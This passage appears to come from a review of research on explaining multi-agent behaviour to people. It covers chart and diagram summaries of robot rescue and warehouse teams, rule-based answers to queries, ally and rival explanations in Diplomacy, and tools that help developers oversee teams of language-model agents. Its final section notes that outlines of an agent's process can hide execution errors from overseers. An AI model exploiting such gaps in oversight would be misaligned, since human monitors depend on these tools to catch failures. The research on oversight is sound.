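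4. The program keeps only the steps at which a robot finishes a task. If two robots finish the same task at the same step, it counts them as cooperating.

The result is a small chart. This is the one for the three robots:

| Robot | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Rescues victim | | Fights fire |
| Ground robot 1 | | Removes obstacle | |
| Ground robot 2 | Rescues victim | Removes obstacle | |

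Boggess and colleagues made such charts in under a second for teams of up to 19 warehouse robots. But a chart describes only one sequence, and even the most probable sequence may be uncommon. If each of the seven transitions in the example had a probability of 0.8, the team would follow that exact path only 21% of the time, although other paths might produce the same chart. The chart also shows which robots did each task but not which others could have done it. In the example, either ground robot could have helped the drone rescue the victim.

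In a user study, 116 people answered questions about simulated rescue missions, such as which robots were needed to remove an obstacle. They saw charts or animations of the same sequence. Both formats summarised the whole team's behaviour, so this part of the study did not compare explanations of overall behaviour with explanations of individual actions. People averaged 1.8 correct answers out of 2 with charts and 0.9 with animations (p ≤ .01), yet they rated the charts significantly higher only for completeness. The researchers suggest that people liked watching the robots move. Similarly, people who had to predict a self-driving car's behaviour did best with a decision tree but found simplified text more useful.

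### Asking about particular behaviour

The program can use the same record of the team's behaviour to answer three types of question: when robots do something, why they don't do it in a given situation, and what they do under certain conditions. To answer "When does the drone rescue the victim?", the program separates the situations in which the drone may rescue the victim from those in which it does not. An algorithm then finds the shortest logical rule that distinguishes the two groups, and a template turns the rule into a sentence.

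An earlier method for single agents gives poor answers when applied to a team. Its answer to this query includes an irrelevant fact, whether a ground robot has detected the fire, and omits that the drone needs a ground robot's help. Boggess and colleagues therefore specify which robots and facts matter for each task. With four rescue robots, this filter also let the method answer a "when" query in 31 milliseconds, whereas the unfiltered method had not finished after an hour.

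The same 116 people answered 5.2 out of 6 questions correctly with filtered answers and 2.3 with unfiltered ones (p ≤ .01). They also rated the filtered answers higher on all seven qualities in the questionnaire, including satisfaction and trust. Judging by the reported statistics, the researchers' test appears to have treated every response as independent, although each person gave several, so it overstates the certainty. The difference is large enough that a test correcting for this would probably still detect it. However, the unfiltered answers were a weak comparison because they often left out the cooperation people needed to know about.

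Some queries produce partly global explanations. The answer to "when" is a general rule about one action, while the answer to "why not" is local to a particular situation.

### When each robot decides for itself

A joint policy can use information from every robot. In a building where walls block radio signals, each robot may have to act on what it alone observes, with no shared clock. The order of tasks can then vary from one run to the next, and even a record of a single run may not show which of two tasks came first. Suppose the robots' own records are as follows (an invented example):

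| Robot | Tasks in the order it finished them |
|---|---|
| Ground robot 1 | Clear the door, lift the beam |
| Ground robot 2 | Search room 9, lift the beam, rescue the victim |
| Drone | Put out the fire, rescue the victim |

The robots cleared the door and searched room 9 before they lifted the beam, and they lifted the beam and put out the fire before the rescue. But the records do not show whether they cleared the door before they searched room 9, or whether they put out the fire before they lifted the beam, so they could have finished the five tasks in eight different orders.

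*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) uses one Hasse diagram to cover all eight. The diagram shows each task once, with the names of the robots that did it, and has arrows only where the records establish an order.

Their answers to queries also distinguish what is certain from what is not. If a user asks when the ground robots lift the beam, the answer might be that they must first clear the door and search room 9, and that the drone *may* need to put out the fire. "May" means that the order is unclear from the recorded runs. "Must" is also inferred from those runs, so if ground robot 2 always happened to search room 9 first, the method could wrongly present that search as a requirement.

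The approach works less well when the robots are highly independent. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, the explanation for a "when" query contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones, which gives an operator little to act on. In another test, nine rescue robots with seven tasks produced 100 different diagrams in 100 runs. The researchers note that these diagrams had only six different arrow counts, but diagrams with the same number of arrows can describe very different plans. They suggest showing people the most frequent diagram, but in this test each diagram appeared only once, so any choice would represent one run in 100.

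Twenty people tested the summaries and, on average, answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with them, compared with 3.1 with a separate chart of each robot's policy (p ≤ .01). This is close to a direct comparison of team-level and agent-level explanations, since both versions described overall behaviour. The result suggests that a team summary is better for questions about who does what and in which order. However, the format also changed, from flowcharts to a table and a list of rules. As in the 2022 study, people rated the new summaries significantly higher only for completeness.

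Another 21 people used the answers to queries to predict what robots would do. The effect size in the table is the average improvement over a baseline method, divided by the standard deviation of people's improvements. A value of 0.8 usually counts as large.

| Query | What people predicted | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| When | Whether robots would complete a task in a situation shown on a map | 2.16 |
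| Why not | Whether robots would succeed in a new situation, after reading why they had failed in another | 2.96 |
| What | Which tasks could come next | 2.69 |

All three improvements were significant (p ≤ .01), and people rated the new answers higher on all seven qualities. But some questions accepted "maybe" as an answer or asked what *could* happen, and the baseline listed only definite conditions, so people who read it lacked information they needed.

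### Choosing between a summary and a query

A summary can show the overall plan, such as which robots work together, who does each task and what comes first. Boggess and colleagues point out that it does not explain local decisions. A team leader could use a summary to decide where to send a medic, but would need a query to find out why the ground robots had not moved the beam. The summary can also help the leader choose the right query. Without it, a leader who doesn't know that moving the beam takes two robots might ask only why one of them is waiting.

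Each pair of experiments tested a new method against a baseline, and the summaries and queries came with different questions. Neither pair compared a summary with an answer to a query. The participants studied the robots without working with them or controlling them. The results therefore show that some explanations of teams are better than others, but not whether people do better with global or local ones.

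### Allies and rivals

When agents have partly conflicting interests, they may have no common plan to summarise. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2024) explains one player's move by its likely effect on all the players. Its main example is the board game Diplomacy, in which seven countries compete for territory but benefit from temporary alliances.

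A program explains a move by simulating the next turn many times with that move fixed and averaging the result for each player. If Austria helps Turkey defend Constantinople and attacks Venice, for example, the explanation shows that the move is friendly to Turkey and hostile to Italy. The program identifies allies and rivals by running more simulations, in which every player moves freely, and calculating the correlation between each pair's results. A value near 1 means two players tend to gain together, and a value near −1 means one tends to gain when the other loses.

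The researchers analysed answers from 23 people who knew the game. Each rated two possible strategies before and after seeing an explanation, and saw a different type of explanation on each of three boards.

| Explanation | More willing to choose the better strategy | Felt they better understood its effect on friends and enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Other players' likely moves | 57% | 23% |
| Effects on each player, with allies and rivals | 65% | 36% |
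| Both | 65% | 41% |

All of these changes were statistically significant except the 23% change (p = .10). People rated the combined explanation highest on all seven qualities except simplicity, but the study had too few participants to test those differences reliably.

In a second study, 33 computer science students judged messages between three language-model agents that were trying to avoid punishment for a robbery. In 73% of cases, the students moved towards the message that the program rated as better after they saw an explanation. In 59% of cases, their view of which agent was more trustworthy also changed in the expected direction.

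These figures show that people followed the explanations, but not that they made better decisions. The "better" choice was the one with the higher expected result, and the explanations displayed estimates of that result. Neither study had a group that reconsidered its answers without an explanation. The second study also excluded five people who said they did not understand the explanations, which makes the explanations look more helpful than they were.

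### Overseeing teams of language-model agents

Teams of language-model agents can produce hundreds of messages in a single task. According to *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of trust and security in such systems, explaining what a team did requires tracing what each agent did and how the agents worked together to produce the result.

*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment to a comparison of levels. Twelve developers tried to find out why a team of agents had answered a question wrongly. One agent made plans and instructed others, which searched the web, read files, and wrote and ran code. Each developer examined one case with only a chronological log, and another with the log plus summaries of the overall plan and the steps within it.

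| | Log only | Log and summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Share of failures that all three people examining a case found | 20% | 58% |

The differences in confidence and in the number of failures found were significant (both p < .05). The summaries especially helped people notice impractical plans and skipped steps, which are hard to see in a long log. But the study had no list of correct answers, so some of the extra "failures" may have been mistakes. The summaries also labelled steps as completed or failed, and people may have agreed more because they had read the same labels.

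The developers had the log in both conditions, so the study shows the benefit of adding an overview to the details, not of replacing the details with an overview. Summaries alone could be risky. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that an outline of an agent's process can hide errors in how it carried out the steps, while a full list of steps is overwhelming. The summaries in Sheng and colleagues' study also covered only one task, so they were narrower than a global explanation of the team. Five of the 12 developers did look for more general patterns, filtering for successes and failures to learn what the agents could and could not do.

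Two smaller studies tested new interfaces but did not isolate the effect of the level of explanation. For *XAgen*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who worked with teams of agents. These participants wanted both team-level information (a clear view of the whole workflow) and agent-level information (a way to trace failures to individual agents). Eight other people then preferred a tool with a flowchart over raw logs and a commercial dashboard, but the tool also included an AI judge that pointed out likely errors.

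*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for supervising many agents at once, with several levels of detail. Eight people took 38% less time to answer questions about agents' work with it than with an existing dashboard (90 seconds per question against 145, p = .023). However, each set of questions was about a single agent's run, and both interfaces offered the same kinds of information.
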